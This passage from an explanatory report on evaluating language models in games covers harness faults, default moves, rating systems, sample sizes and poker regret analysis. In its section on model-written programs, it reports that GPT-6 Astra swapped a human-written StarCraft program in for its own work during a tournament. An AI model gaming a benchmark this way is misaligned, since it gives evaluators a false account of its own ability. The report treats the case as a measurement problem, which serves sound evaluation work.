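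When a model orders an archer to attack an enemy one hexagon out of range, the game rejects the order, and the list of completed moves contains no attack. If this happens often, a model that plays aggressively but misjudges distance will seem cautious. The log therefore has to include attempted moves as well as completed ones.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model fails to give a usable move. They can return an error message and let it try again, which leaves the choice of move to the model but takes time and may give it a hint. If they substitute a random legal move, as TCG-Bench does, the game record includes moves the model didn't choose. If they declare a forfeit, as ChessArena does, a model can lose because of a formatting mistake. A fixed default move is the riskiest option in a study of dispositions, because the same move appears after every failure and looks like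 the model's choice.

### When an empty answer counts as a strategy

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this fault in their own benchmark, as they report in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. In February 2026 they had seven models play 1,855 games, including a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an auction. After releasing their results, they compared the recorded moves with the models' raw answers and withdrew several of their main findings.

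A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer caused the problem. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Reasoning models use tokens on hidden reasoning before they write the visible answer, and two of them, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini, often reached the limit before they had started that answer. The harness then filled in a move without marking it as a substitute. The next table shows the effect on Kimi K2.

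| Game | Move recorded after an empty or unusable answer | Share of Kimi K2's moves affected | How the model appeared to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim 1, and challenge any claim of 5 or 6 | 99.5% | It never bluffed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | It betrayed cooperative partners |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | 88.8% | It bid exactly as in equilibrium |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get three points if they cooperate and one point if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets five and the other gets nothing. The first release credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing", but most of those defections were empty answers recorded as defections. They scored very well against opponents that kept cooperating. They also made the whole group look less cooperative. Recorded cooperation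 fell to 76% over the course of the game, while the models that did answer still cooperated about 90% of the time in the last five of the 15 rounds.

In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from one to six and must claim a number at least that high. The higher claim earns three points and a tie earns one. A player who catches a bluff gains four points and the bluffer loses four. After a false accusation, the accuser loses two and the honest player gains two. The substitute claim of 1 was too low to be legal whenever the secret number was above one, but the harness did not enforce that rule. It also accepted models' own claims that broke the rule, which made up 3.2% of DeepSeek V3's moves.

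The substitute moves even produced a false sign of learning. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a challenge earns

4p − 2(1 − p)

points on average, which is zero when p is one third. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun later computed, players holding a one or a two always bluff and the others never do. One third of all claims are then bluffs, but among players holding a three or less the share is two thirds. The first release had set the target for these low-number players at 34%, using payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. The recorded rate drifted down to 34% in the last rounds, so the models appeared to be approaching equilibrium play. Much of the drift came from substitute moves, which never bluff. In real answers, the models bluffed with low numbers between 48% and 64% of the time and did not move steadily towards either figure.

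Kimi K2's games had also changed its opponents' ratings, so deleting it from the ranking would not have been enough. Facing opponents that played default moves had raised the other models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the automatic defections had lowered them by 116 to 144 points. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to remove the affected games and recalculate every rating. They also withdrew a claim that models good at the bluffing game were bad at predicting a partner's confidence, because only four models had enough valid answers in both games, too few to test it.

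Another error came from the analysis software. The first release reported that bluffing disappeared when the researchers described the game in formal or minimal language. But the software was looking for data in a part of the log that was empty for the reworded games, and it reported the missing data as a bluff rate of zero. The corrected rates, again for players holding a three or less, are very different:

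| Model | Original description | Formal description | Minimal description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |

With the original description, GPT-4o-mini looks far more honest than Claude Haiku, but with the other two it bluffs slightly more than Haiku. The experiment had only ten games per cell, and the descriptions differed in more than style. Only the original used the word "bluff", while the other two showed the range of claims available to the player in each round. The result is still good evidence that a bluff rate measured with one prompt may not hold with another.

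### Thinking while the game runs

Time limits cause a similar problem without any empty answers. Li and colleagues measured the cost of thinking during a real-time game by running STAR in two modes. In one, the game waited for each model to finish. In the other, it kept going. These are some of the win rates from their March 2026 paper:

| Model | Game waits | Game keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
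| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |

The two modes had different sets of opponents, so the size of each change is not exact, but the reversal between the two Qwen models is still striking. They are versions of the same model, except that the Thinking version reasons at length before it answers. It did better when the game waited. The Instruct version did better when the game kept going, taking 492 actions per game to the Thinking version's 95, even though a larger share of its tool calls failed. But speed alone was not enough, since Kimi-K2-Instruct, which also answers without long reasoning, won only 34% of its real-time games.

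How fast a model answers also depends on the computers that run it. Li and colleagues attribute part of GLM-4.6's success to well-optimised servers. A real-time result therefore describes a model on a particular service, and the same model could do worse on a slower one.

Slow play can look like extreme caution. In one of Swerdlow's StarCraft matches, Grok 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting wrote 11,138 tokens of reasoning but sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a combat unit. Swerdlow judged that Grok's games looked more like a failure to keep observing and acting than like bad strategy.

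The same delay can make an opponent's aggression look better than it is. Models running in Codex often sent a single worker across the map to harass the enemy base. This worked surprisingly well because the defending agent spent dozens of seconds thinking about the intruder and neglected everything else. The attack's success against a slow opponent doesn't show that it would be a good opening against a fast one.

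More reasoning did not always hurt. Swerdlow ran 171 matches, with 18 games for each combination of model and reasoning setting. OpenAI's Astra won all 18 at its highest setting, 16 at medium and 14 at low, even though it took twice as many actions per minute at low as at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol won 11, 13 and 12 games at the same three settings, differences that could easily be luck. An evaluator has to try several settings, because neither the fastest nor the one with the most reasoning is certain to bring out a model's best play.

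### When the model writes a program that plays

StarSkirmish avoids the delay by having the model think before the match. In McPheeters's set-up, the model starts from a skeleton program that only gathers resources. It has an hour to play practice games, read the logs and revise the code, and then the harness takes whatever is in the folder.

If the program attacks early in every game, the model may have judged early attacks to be strong, or it may have run out of time before it could write a defence. The match shows only the finished program, so an evaluator has to read the record of how the model wrote it to find out why it attacks. In McPheeters's results, published in October 2026, the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, with an average win rate of 37% after practising almost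 entirely against weaker opponents.

Having models write programs to play the game also changes how much evidence the games provide. Each model wrote five programs, and each program played 234 games, for a total of 1,170 games per model. That is plenty for measuring how well each program plays, but each model made only five attempts at writing one. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst programs were 18 percentage points apart, compared with nine for GPT-6 Astra. A test with one program per model could have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

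The harness affects the programming as well. In the first version of StarSkirmish, all models used the same neutral software at a high reasoning setting. In the second, each used its own company's coding software at the highest reasoning setting available. This is a reasonable way to get the best from each model, but each score now reflects both the model and its software. Because the software and the reasoning setting both changed, a difference in results between the two versions can't be attributed to either one.

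A program may not be the model's own work. In October 2026, two articles reported that Astra had swapped in a leading human-written program during a StarSkirmish tournament (Kotzer, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, 2026; IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft*, 2026). Any wins by that program would be evidence of its programmer's skill at StarCraft. The swap may be evidence of a willingness to take shortcuts, depending on what the instructions allowed. In the second version of the benchmark, released later that month, the models had no internet access while they worked.

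### Checks to run before interpreting a move

1. **Read the exact text the model received.** Ask someone who knows the game to choose a move from that text alone. If they can't find the better move, the model's failure to find it says little about its strategy.
2. **Compare the description of the game with the code.** Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first release described a prisoner's dilemma of random length with a known maximum. The actual games always lasted 15 rounds, and the models knew nothing about the length, so the standard argument for defecting in a game with a known end did not apply.
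3. **Look up what the model asked for.** If it ignored a threat, find out whether it had requested the relevant report. Then replay the position with the report in the prompt.
4. **Try every important command in the same position.** Attack, retreat and the peaceful alternatives all have to work. A simple scripted player using the same tools will expose many faults before an expensive model does.
5. **Check what the model still remembered.** Look for the earlier plan in the text it received, and for any summary or subagent that may have lost it.
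6. **Keep the raw answer, the attempted move and the executed move.** Treat a move as the model's own only if it can be recovered from the raw answer.
7. **Count failed answers separately for each model and each game.** Record missing data as missing, never as zero. If substitute moves have affected a match, recalculate the opponents' ratings too.
8. **Change the limits.** Replay the position with more tokens and, in a real-time game, with the clock stopped. If a passive model starts to attack, the limit was at least part of the reason for its caution.
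9. **Reword the prompt.** Keep the rules and payoffs the same, and remove loaded words and labels.
10. **Establish who made the move.** It may have come from the model, one of its subagents, a program it wrote or a program it found.
11. **Repeat the position.** Count how often the model chooses the same move.

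## Choosing opponents and keeping score

Once the harness works, the evaluator has to choose the model's opponents and decide how to score the results. A model that wins 70% of its games may be strong, or it may have met weak opponents and had some luck.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

A win rate is the share of games a player wins. Some evaluators count a draw as half a win, and others leave draws out. Two models' win rates are comparable only if the models faced equally strong opponents under the same conditions, such as moving first equally often.

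The Elo scale takes the strength of the opponents into account. If players i and j have the ratings R<sub>i</sub> and R<sub>j</sub>, then i's expected score against j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>)/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two players with the same rating each expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91. To rate a group of models, a program searches for the ratings that best fit all their results. Only differences between ratings matter, so evaluators can put the zero point anywhere.

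The Elo formula assumes that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A an expected score of 0.76 against C, whatever their styles of play.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle apply this method in Game Arena. By November 2026 they had rated 39 models from four companies in ten games, including chess, checkers, poker and a bargaining game. When a player's seat can affect the result, models replay a match with the seats swapped and the same random starting conditions. The overall rating weights all ten games equally, however many matches the models played in each.

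A full tournament is expensive, so a scheduling program assigns more matches to pairs whose order is still uncertain. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of the matches allowed, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. The models played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, which cut the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Plomecka and colleagues checked the scheduler against an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had all played one another. The scheduler recovered almost the same ranking from 24% of the games.

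Overall ratings can still obscure large differences in performance across games. In the first release of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only four points apart. Opus 5 beat Sol at checkers and most other board games but not at chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking by 63 points but came last of 39 models in one of the ten games.

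### When the results form a circle

Suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If every pair plays equally often, each model wins half its games and all three get the same Elo rating. The ratings predict even odds in every game, although the result of every game is certain.

The order can also come out wrong. If two close copies of B are added, as might happen when a company enters several versions of one model, the ratings change even though A, B and C play as before. A now beats three opponents and loses only to C, so it wins 75% of its games. Each version of B beats C, loses to A and splits its games with the other versions, so it wins 50%. C beats only A and wins 25%. The best-fitting Elo ratings put A about 158 points above each version of B and 316 above C. By the Elo formula, A should score 0.86 against C, but it loses all their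 games.

An equilibrium rating is one way to deal with this problem, and Game Arena uses one for Werewolf. Kelly's announcement of the Werewolf ranking leaves the method to a separate technical post, but the general idea is to treat choosing a model as a game. Two imaginary players each pick a model, and the table of match results determines who wins. An analyst finds an equilibrium of this game and rates each model by how well it does against the equilibrium mix. In the circle, the equilibrium is to pick A, B and C a third of the time each. Every model scores 0.5 against that mix, so all three get the same rating. Copies of B split B's third among themselves, so adding them doesn't change the ratings.

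This approach assumes that the opponents in the equilibrium mix are the ones that matter, so a model gets no credit for beating weak players outside it. The table of results also has to be accurate, because a few lucky games could change which models are in the mix. Werewolf's teams and unequal roles complicate the calculation. C beats A even though their ratings are equal, so evaluators should publish the results for every pair alongside any ranking.

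### Other models or fixed programs

Ratings from games between models depend on which other models are playing. Although GPT-5.5 had not changed, its overall rating on Game Arena fell from 311 to 284 as the field grew from 23 models to 39 and the team updated the harness for some of them. Plomecka and colleagues limit this drift by holding the average rating of 15 unchanged entries constant, but they note that all the ratings still depend on the pool of models and the set of games.

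The alternative is an **anchor opponent**, a fixed program of known strength that every model plays. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds ladders of anchors for eight games from programs on Botzone, an online platform where people enter game-playing programs against one another. Level 0 makes random legal moves. The programs on each higher level usually win 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. A model moves up if it wins at least half of its decided games against the programs on its current level. Its score combines its level with its progress towards the next, which is twice its win rate. A model that wins 34% of its games at level 1 is 68% of the way to level 2.

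With anchor programs as opponents, adding a model takes about the same number of games regardless of how many models have already been tested. In a full tournament, a fortieth model would need 39 new pairings. Scores also stay comparable over time, because next year's models can play the same programs.

The ladder has to suit the models, though. In results from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro did best of five leading models in every game except chess, where GPT-5.2 came first. But GPT-5.2 won no games against the level 2 chess programs, and the other four models won none at level 1. The steps on the chess ladder are so large that the ladder barely separates the models. The poker ladder is too short to measure Gemini 3 Pro's full strength, because the model won at least half its matches against the strongest poker program available.

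A fixed program also has fixed habits, and a model that happens to exploit one will look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues therefore used several programs that worked by different methods on each level where they could. They also ran a small Reversi tournament between the models, which produced the same top two as the ladder. Anchors are better for tracking progress over months, but evaluators still need games against other models to learn how a model plays against opponents like itself.

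### A reversal in StarCraft

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12 video games. In StarCraft II, the models played both the game's built-in opponents and one another. Against the built-in opponents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won half, and Minitron-8B, a small open model, won none. When the models played one another, Claude came first, and Minitron-8B was in the second group with GPT-4o.

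Minitron-8B also came first among the models in Street Fighter III, a fighting game in which it had been mediocre against the computer. Park and colleagues suggest that an active opponent may change what the game requires. That could explain the pattern, as could a circle of the kind described above. But the reversal may well be luck. Each pair of models played only one game of StarCraft, so each of the seven ratings is based on six games, and a player with an even chance in every game would win at least four of six about a third of the time. The results against the built-in opponents are hardly more reliable, since the spread reported for Claude corresponds to two wins in four games.

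### How many games are enough

Suppose a model's true win rate against an anchor is 55%, in a game without draws, and an evaluator wants to show that it differs from 50%. After n games, chance makes the observed win rate vary around the true one with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed rate has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For the model to pass this threshold 80% of the time, its true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. The gap of 0.05 must therefore equal 2.80 standard deviations:

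0.05 = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 28 and n = 784.

Halving the gap between a model's true win rate and 50% quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. A true win rate of 60% takes 196 games to detect, while 52% takes 4,900. Comparing two models that each play the anchor takes about twice as many games per model, because both win rates are uncertain. The calculation assumes that the games are independent. If a model repeats the same moves in game after game, 784 games provide less evidence than 784 independent games would.

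BotzoneBench used 32 or 64 games against each program. Even with 64 games, the margin of error on the win rate is about 12 percentage points. In poker, GPT-5.2's 96.8% progress at level 1 corresponds to a 48.4% win rate, so one or two more wins would have put it on level 2.

### Removing luck from poker

Evaluators can also reduce the luck in each game. The simplest way is to deal the same cards twice and swap the seats, as GENSTRAT's tournament did. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses a more thorough method, AIVAT, which estimates how much each random event helped or hurt a player and subtracts that amount from the result. If a pair of aces earns five chips more than an average hand, a player who receives aces and wins 12 chips gets credit for seven. The corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they favour no player even if the estimates are rough.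 AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third. Because the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, evaluators need only about a tenth as many.

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for 14 language-model set-ups. Each played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium. They also tested simple scripts for comparison. They measured results in big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and strong professionals win about five big blinds per hundred hands.

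| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands, adjusted for luck |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Script that always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Script that always bets everything | −380.6 ± 4.3 |

Every model lost, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached the top of Botzone's poker ladder. The leading models are too close to rank. The scripted players make the other scores easier to interpret, since Grok 4 did about as well as a player that folds every hand and GPT-4 did much worse. Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they shared a suit.

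As in GENSTRAT's solved games, a good result against an equilibrium opponent does not rule out habits that others could exploit. Provost and colleagues call it a frequency mistake when a player makes a sound move too often or too rarely. GPT-5.3 made such mistakes when facing an opening bet. It raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it never took advantage of this pattern. An opponent who did might win more from GPT-5.3 than the table suggests.

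### Wins that come from opponents' errors

A model can also win because its opponents fail to follow the rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, where 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. The organisers rated the agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each player's strength and how uncertain that estimate is. Unlike basic Elo, TrueSkill can handle teams and games with more than two players.

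One of the games was Secret Mafia, which resembles Werewolf. In the division for small models, the top agent made an invalid move in four of its 130 games, while at least one opponent did so in 129. An opponent's error led to a forfeit in 61 games. The top agents' games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game. The ranking therefore rewarded agents for surviving other agents' errors and is poor evidence of skill at deception.

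As a rule of thumb, the organisers suggest that a high rank shows robustness to opponents' failures, not strategic skill, if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its normal length. A low error rate can also mislead. The competition's three-player prisoner's dilemma recorded no errors, partly because the harness turned every invalid answer into "cooperate", the same kind of default move that spoiled Pechon-Elkins and Chun's results.

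To rate later entrants, the organisers froze a group of highly ranked agents that seldom made errors. Each new agent plays them on a fixed schedule, and only the new agent's rating changes. The frozen agents are close to anchors for conversational games, which have few strong conventional programs. All of the frozen agents run on models with downloadable weights, so no company can withdraw them.

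### Scoring a long game before it ends

In an eight-player game of Civilization, an average player wins one time in eight and each game takes hours, so collecting enough wins to compare models is rarely practical. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores players on how well they are doing during the game. This benchmark uses Civilization V and is different from the CivBench of Andrews and colleagues. The language model chooses the strategy, such as which kind of victory to pursue and how much weight to give to attack, and the game's built-in AI moves the units.

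The researchers ran 307 games with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and published the results in April 2026. They added games without language models and trained a neural network on all 551 games. The network estimates each player's chance of winning on a given turn from the game's own score and measures of technology, economy, military strength, diplomacy and culture. The researchers averaged each player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compared the average with that of the strongest player. They then fitted Elo ratings to these standings, with the built-in AI set at 1500.

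They tested the network on games it had not seen in training. When one position from an eventual winner and one from an eventual loser are picked at random, the network gives the winner's position the higher estimate 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the game's own score and 50% for guessing. They also checked whether the network relied on plausible signs of success, and found that growth and diplomatic influence both mattered. They then compared seven ways of estimating the chance of winning, and the resulting ratings had an average correlation of 0.925. That agreement is reassuring, but all seven methods learned from the same games and may share the same mistakes.

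No model was clearly better overall than the built-in AI. Four set-ups, with ratings between 1491 and 1503, were too close to it to tell apart. A version of the built-in AI with most of its strategic choices disabled or random scored 1339, which is roughly the scale's floor. Some ratings settled after 20 to 30 games, but others needed 50 to 60. One version of Qwen 3.5 began at about 1550 and ended near 1425, so an evaluator who stopped early would have ranked it above the built-in AI.

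A progress score can underrate a plan that succeeds late. In 146 of the 551 games, the eventual winner did not have the best standing over the game as a whole, and the researchers had to correct the result so that the winner came first. The network also made little use of information about wars, even when the winner won by conquest. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the game's own score, which already reflects military advantage, and to the network's design, which processes one turn at a time and so can't track a campaign. A player who gives up growth to prepare a decisive attack may therefore get a low score until the attack succeeds. Anyone using such a score to study aggression should check it against games that ended in a late conquest.

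### Game Arena's latest standings

The table shows Game Arena's top five models in chess and poker, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Place | Chess, 11 November 2026 | Poker, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1648 (1608–1687) | GPT-6 Astra, 439 (418–458) |
| 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1459 (1422–1496) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 417 (403–433) |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, 1437 (1400–1467) | GPT-5.5, 412 (396–431) |
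| 4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1399 (1352–1438) | Claude Fable 5.1, 379 (367–392) |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1372 (1334–1406) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 377 (362–391) |

Gemini 4 Carbon has a clear lead in chess, 188 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.75. In poker, the intervals of the top three models overlap, and neither Gemini 4 model is among the 28 that took part. The ratings in the two columns are not comparable, because each game's scale sets its weakest model at zero. The weakest poker model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranks sixth in chess.

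Werewolf is not one of the ten games in the November ranking. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf standings on 22 January 2026, and they also led in chess when Kelly wrote in early February. By November, Gemini 3 Flash was twelfth in chess.

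## Telling a reasonable strategy from a mistake

Ratings measure how well a model plays over many games, but they don't identify its mistakes. To judge a single move, an evaluator needs a definition of error that doesn't depend on who won.

### What counts as an error

A move is an error if it has positive regret, given what the player could know, what it was trying to achieve and a defensible belief about its opponents. The value of a move a is

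V(a) = Σ<sub>h</sub> b(h) · v(a, h).

Here h is a hidden fact, such as the card an opponent holds, and b(h) is the probability the player assigns to it. The average result of move a if h is true is v(a, h), which depends on how the player expects the opponent to respond. The regret of move a is the highest V among the legal moves minus V(a).

A belief is defensible if the evidence available to the player supports it. Against a stranger, a player can reasonably assume equilibrium play. But after 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent has always played rock, that assumption is no longer defensible, and every move except paper is an error.

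How to measure a result depends on the player's objective. Suppose that in the last hand of a Kuhn poker match, the first player checks and the second player holds the Jack. Checking loses one chip for certain, while betting wins one if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls. A second player who only wants to win the match should check when two chips ahead, because they will still finish one ahead, but should bet when the scores are level, because checking loses the match. A player who wants as many chips as possible should ignore the score.

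This definition does not depend on the outcome of the game. A player who bluffs with the Jack and is called by the King loses two chips, even though an equilibrium policy includes that bluff. When both players follow equilibrium policies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so a losing record in that seat does not prove that the player made errors.

### The same passive habit in two seats

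*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker programs that exploit weak play, gives the full family of equilibrium policies for the first player in Kuhn poker. Each policy corresponds to a number α between 0 and 1/3. The probability of opening with a bet is α with the Jack, 3α with the King and zero with the Queen. If α is zero, the first player never opens with a bet. If this player then faces a bet, they fold the Jack, call with the Queen one time in three and always call with the King.

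Checking the King may look timid, but it costs nothing against an equilibrium opponent, who is equally likely to hold the Jack or the Queen:

- If the first player bets, the Jack folds and the bet wins one chip. The Queen calls one time in three, so the bet wins 4/3 of a chip on average. The overall average is 7/6.
- If the first player checks, the Jack bluffs one time in three and loses two chips to the call, so the check wins 4/3 on average. The Queen checks and loses one. The overall average is again 7/6.

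Suppose the second player holds the King and the first player, who never bets first, has checked. Betting wins one chip if the first player holds the Jack and an average of 4/3 chips if they hold the Queen, or 7/6 overall. Checking ends the hand and wins one chip, so its regret is 1/6 of a chip. The second player holds the King in a third of all hands, so always checking it gives up an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the second player's entire advantage in the game.

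The first player's check gives the opponent a chance to bluff, but the second player's check ends the hand. Betting the King in the second seat carries no risk, because it wins one chip if the opponent folds and two if the opponent calls. No belief about the opponent can make checking the better move. Because the King always wins, the mistake of checking it appears in the record only as a win.

Caution can also hurt the first player. Suppose the player who never opens also folds every Queen to a bet. Against an equilibrium opponent this makes no difference, because calling and folding both lose one chip on average. But an opponent who notices can bluff with every Jack, and the first player then loses 1/6 of a chip per hand instead of 1/18.

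### Mistakes that no single move reveals

Folding every Queen is what Provost and colleagues call a frequency mistake. They contrast it with an expected-value mistake, a move that the equilibrium never uses and that loses against a perfect opponent. Checking the King in the second seat is an expected-value mistake. A test against an equilibrium opponent detects only expected-value mistakes. To find frequency mistakes, an evaluator has to repeat the same situation many times or calculate how much a best response would win against the player's whole policy.

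A model that ought to vary its moves may fail because it doesn't see the need or because it can't produce random choices. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested only the decision to randomise, by supplying the random choices. In the game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players pick an unused horse at the same time. The faster horse earns a point, and equal horses split it. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium policy, because every way of playing against it breaks even on average. In each round, the harness suggested one of the model's remaining horses at random, which the model could accept or ignore.

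Yang then compared two hypotheses: that the model was using the suggestions to randomise, or that it was ignoring them. With seven horses left, a choice that matches the suggestion multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 4.6, and any other choice multiplies them by 0.4. Five models played ten tournaments per pairing under each of three prompts. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, showed little sign of randomising under any prompt. The stronger ones, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the suggestions more when the prompt stated that random choice was an equilibrium, so this result partly measures whether they take advice. When the prompt included the old Chinese story behind the game, o4-mini guessed the equilibrium by itself but doubted it in later rounds.

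Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' predictable choices. This was reasonable, because random play only breaks even against a predictable opponent and a better reply was available. Failing to randomise is an error only if the opponent might exploit the pattern. Yang's measure also misses any model that varies its choices in its own way, since it counts only choices that match the suggested horse.

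### Estimating regret in larger games

Kuhn poker is small enough that evaluators can calculate regret by hand. In larger games, they rely on an exact solver, a strong engine, replays or expert judgement.

Exact solvers are the most reliable, but they work only in small games. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) uses CFR+, a solver that plays a game against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the moves that would have done better. The average of its policies approaches an equilibrium. In each of the paper's five games, including Kuhn poker and a one-die version of Liar's Dice, a perfect opponent could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff against the solver's policy.

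Even with a good solver, a move that differs from the solver's may be just as good. *AlphaExploitem* uses the equilibrium with α = 1/3 as its reference, in which the first player always bets the King. An evaluator who counted matches with that policy would mark every checked King as wrong, although the check has no regret. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own reference policy, and add that measuring distance from an equilibrium also penalises a player who correctly exploits a weak opponent.

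Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues tried to limit this problem in *PokerBench*, a test of 11,000 poker situations with solver-approved answers. They kept only hands in which the solver chose one move more than half the time. This removes the most evenly split decisions, but the solver may still choose another move almost half the time, and at equilibrium the two moves are equally good. A model can therefore lose marks for a sound choice.

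An engine for chess or full-sized poker usually assumes strong play by both sides after the move, so it may undervalue a trap that would work against a weak opponent. When two moves differ by less than the engine's margin of error, the evaluator shouldn't call either a mistake.

An evaluator can compare moves without a solver by returning to the same position, playing each candidate move many times and averaging the results. In the example where the second player holds the King, a check always wins one chip, while a bet wins two chips in one replay out of six on average and one chip in the rest. About 40 replays of the bet are enough to detect the difference, by the same calculation as for win rates. Games with more luck require far more replays.

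The replays have to redraw whatever the player couldn't see. If the opponent held the Jack and every replay keeps that card, betting and checking both win one chip, so the replays don't reveal the error. Saved games often fix such hidden facts, so replays of the turns before the strike on Toulouse, or of lost fights in Slay the Spire, may show what would have worked with hindsight. The results also depend on who plays the rest of the game. A weak model may waste a good attack, so the evaluator has to decide whether to measure the best move for that model or for a stronger player.

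Experts can judge moves in games such as Diplomacy, which have no solver, but knowing the result can influence their opinion. The evaluator should hide the outcome and the player's identity, and ask several experts to compare the available moves before they see which one the model chose.

### Finding the cause of a suspect move

Once a move looks like an error, the evaluator can look for its cause. The table lists seven possible causes for a model in the second seat checking the King, with a test for each.

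| Possible cause | How it could lead to the check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misread rules | The model thinks the first player will act again, so a check sets a trap | Ask what happens after a check, then state the rule in the prompt |
| Missing information | The model takes its King for a Queen, or the prompt leaves out the card | Ask which card it holds, then repeat the card next to the question |
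| Bad arithmetic | The model knows the odds but values the bet at less than one chip | Give it the odds and ask for the two averages, then supply them |
| Short planning | The model never considers that the opponent may call | Ask for every possible reply and its result, then supply the list |
| Wrong belief about the opponent | The model expects the opponent to fold every Queen | Ask how often the opponent calls, then supply the true rate |
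| Different objective | The model wants to win the hand and doesn't care about the size of the pot | Ask what it is trying to maximise, then state that only total chips count |
| Settled disposition | The model prefers to check even when it has everything right | Make all the corrections together, then vary the wording, the language and the opponent |

Each test except the last has a question and a correction. The question shows whether the model misunderstands the point, and the correction shows whether the misunderstanding affected its move. The evaluator should ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that answering it doesn't influence the move. The corrections should be tried one at a time, and each should be repeated because the model's choice may vary between runs. If no single correction changes the move, it may have two causes, and the evaluator should then combine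 corrections.

A correction can also work for the wrong reason. When Kingston and colleagues gave three small open models a record of earlier hands, the models became less likely to repeat one move regardless of the situation. The models may have used the record, or a longer prompt may simply have disrupted a fixed response. The researchers had not tested a prompt of the same length with no useful content, which would distinguish these explanations. The same control is useful for every row in the table.

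### Misreading the game or misjudging it

Misread information can look like poor strategy. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours on the table. The model wrote that it held a king and a queen and had "no pair". Folding would make sense with the hand it described, but not with three of a kind.

Their own system describes the situation to the model correctly, adds advice from expert players and allows only moves those experts consider reasonable. In May 2026, it cut the losses of three models against GTO Wizard AI by 49% to 61%. GPT-5.5, for example, went from losing 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands to losing 5.7. The models could clearly play better than they did with the plain prompt. But the system changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from misreading the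 cards and how much from misapplying poker knowledge. An evaluator could separate the two by adding the description alone first, then the advice.

### Wrong beliefs and unused beliefs

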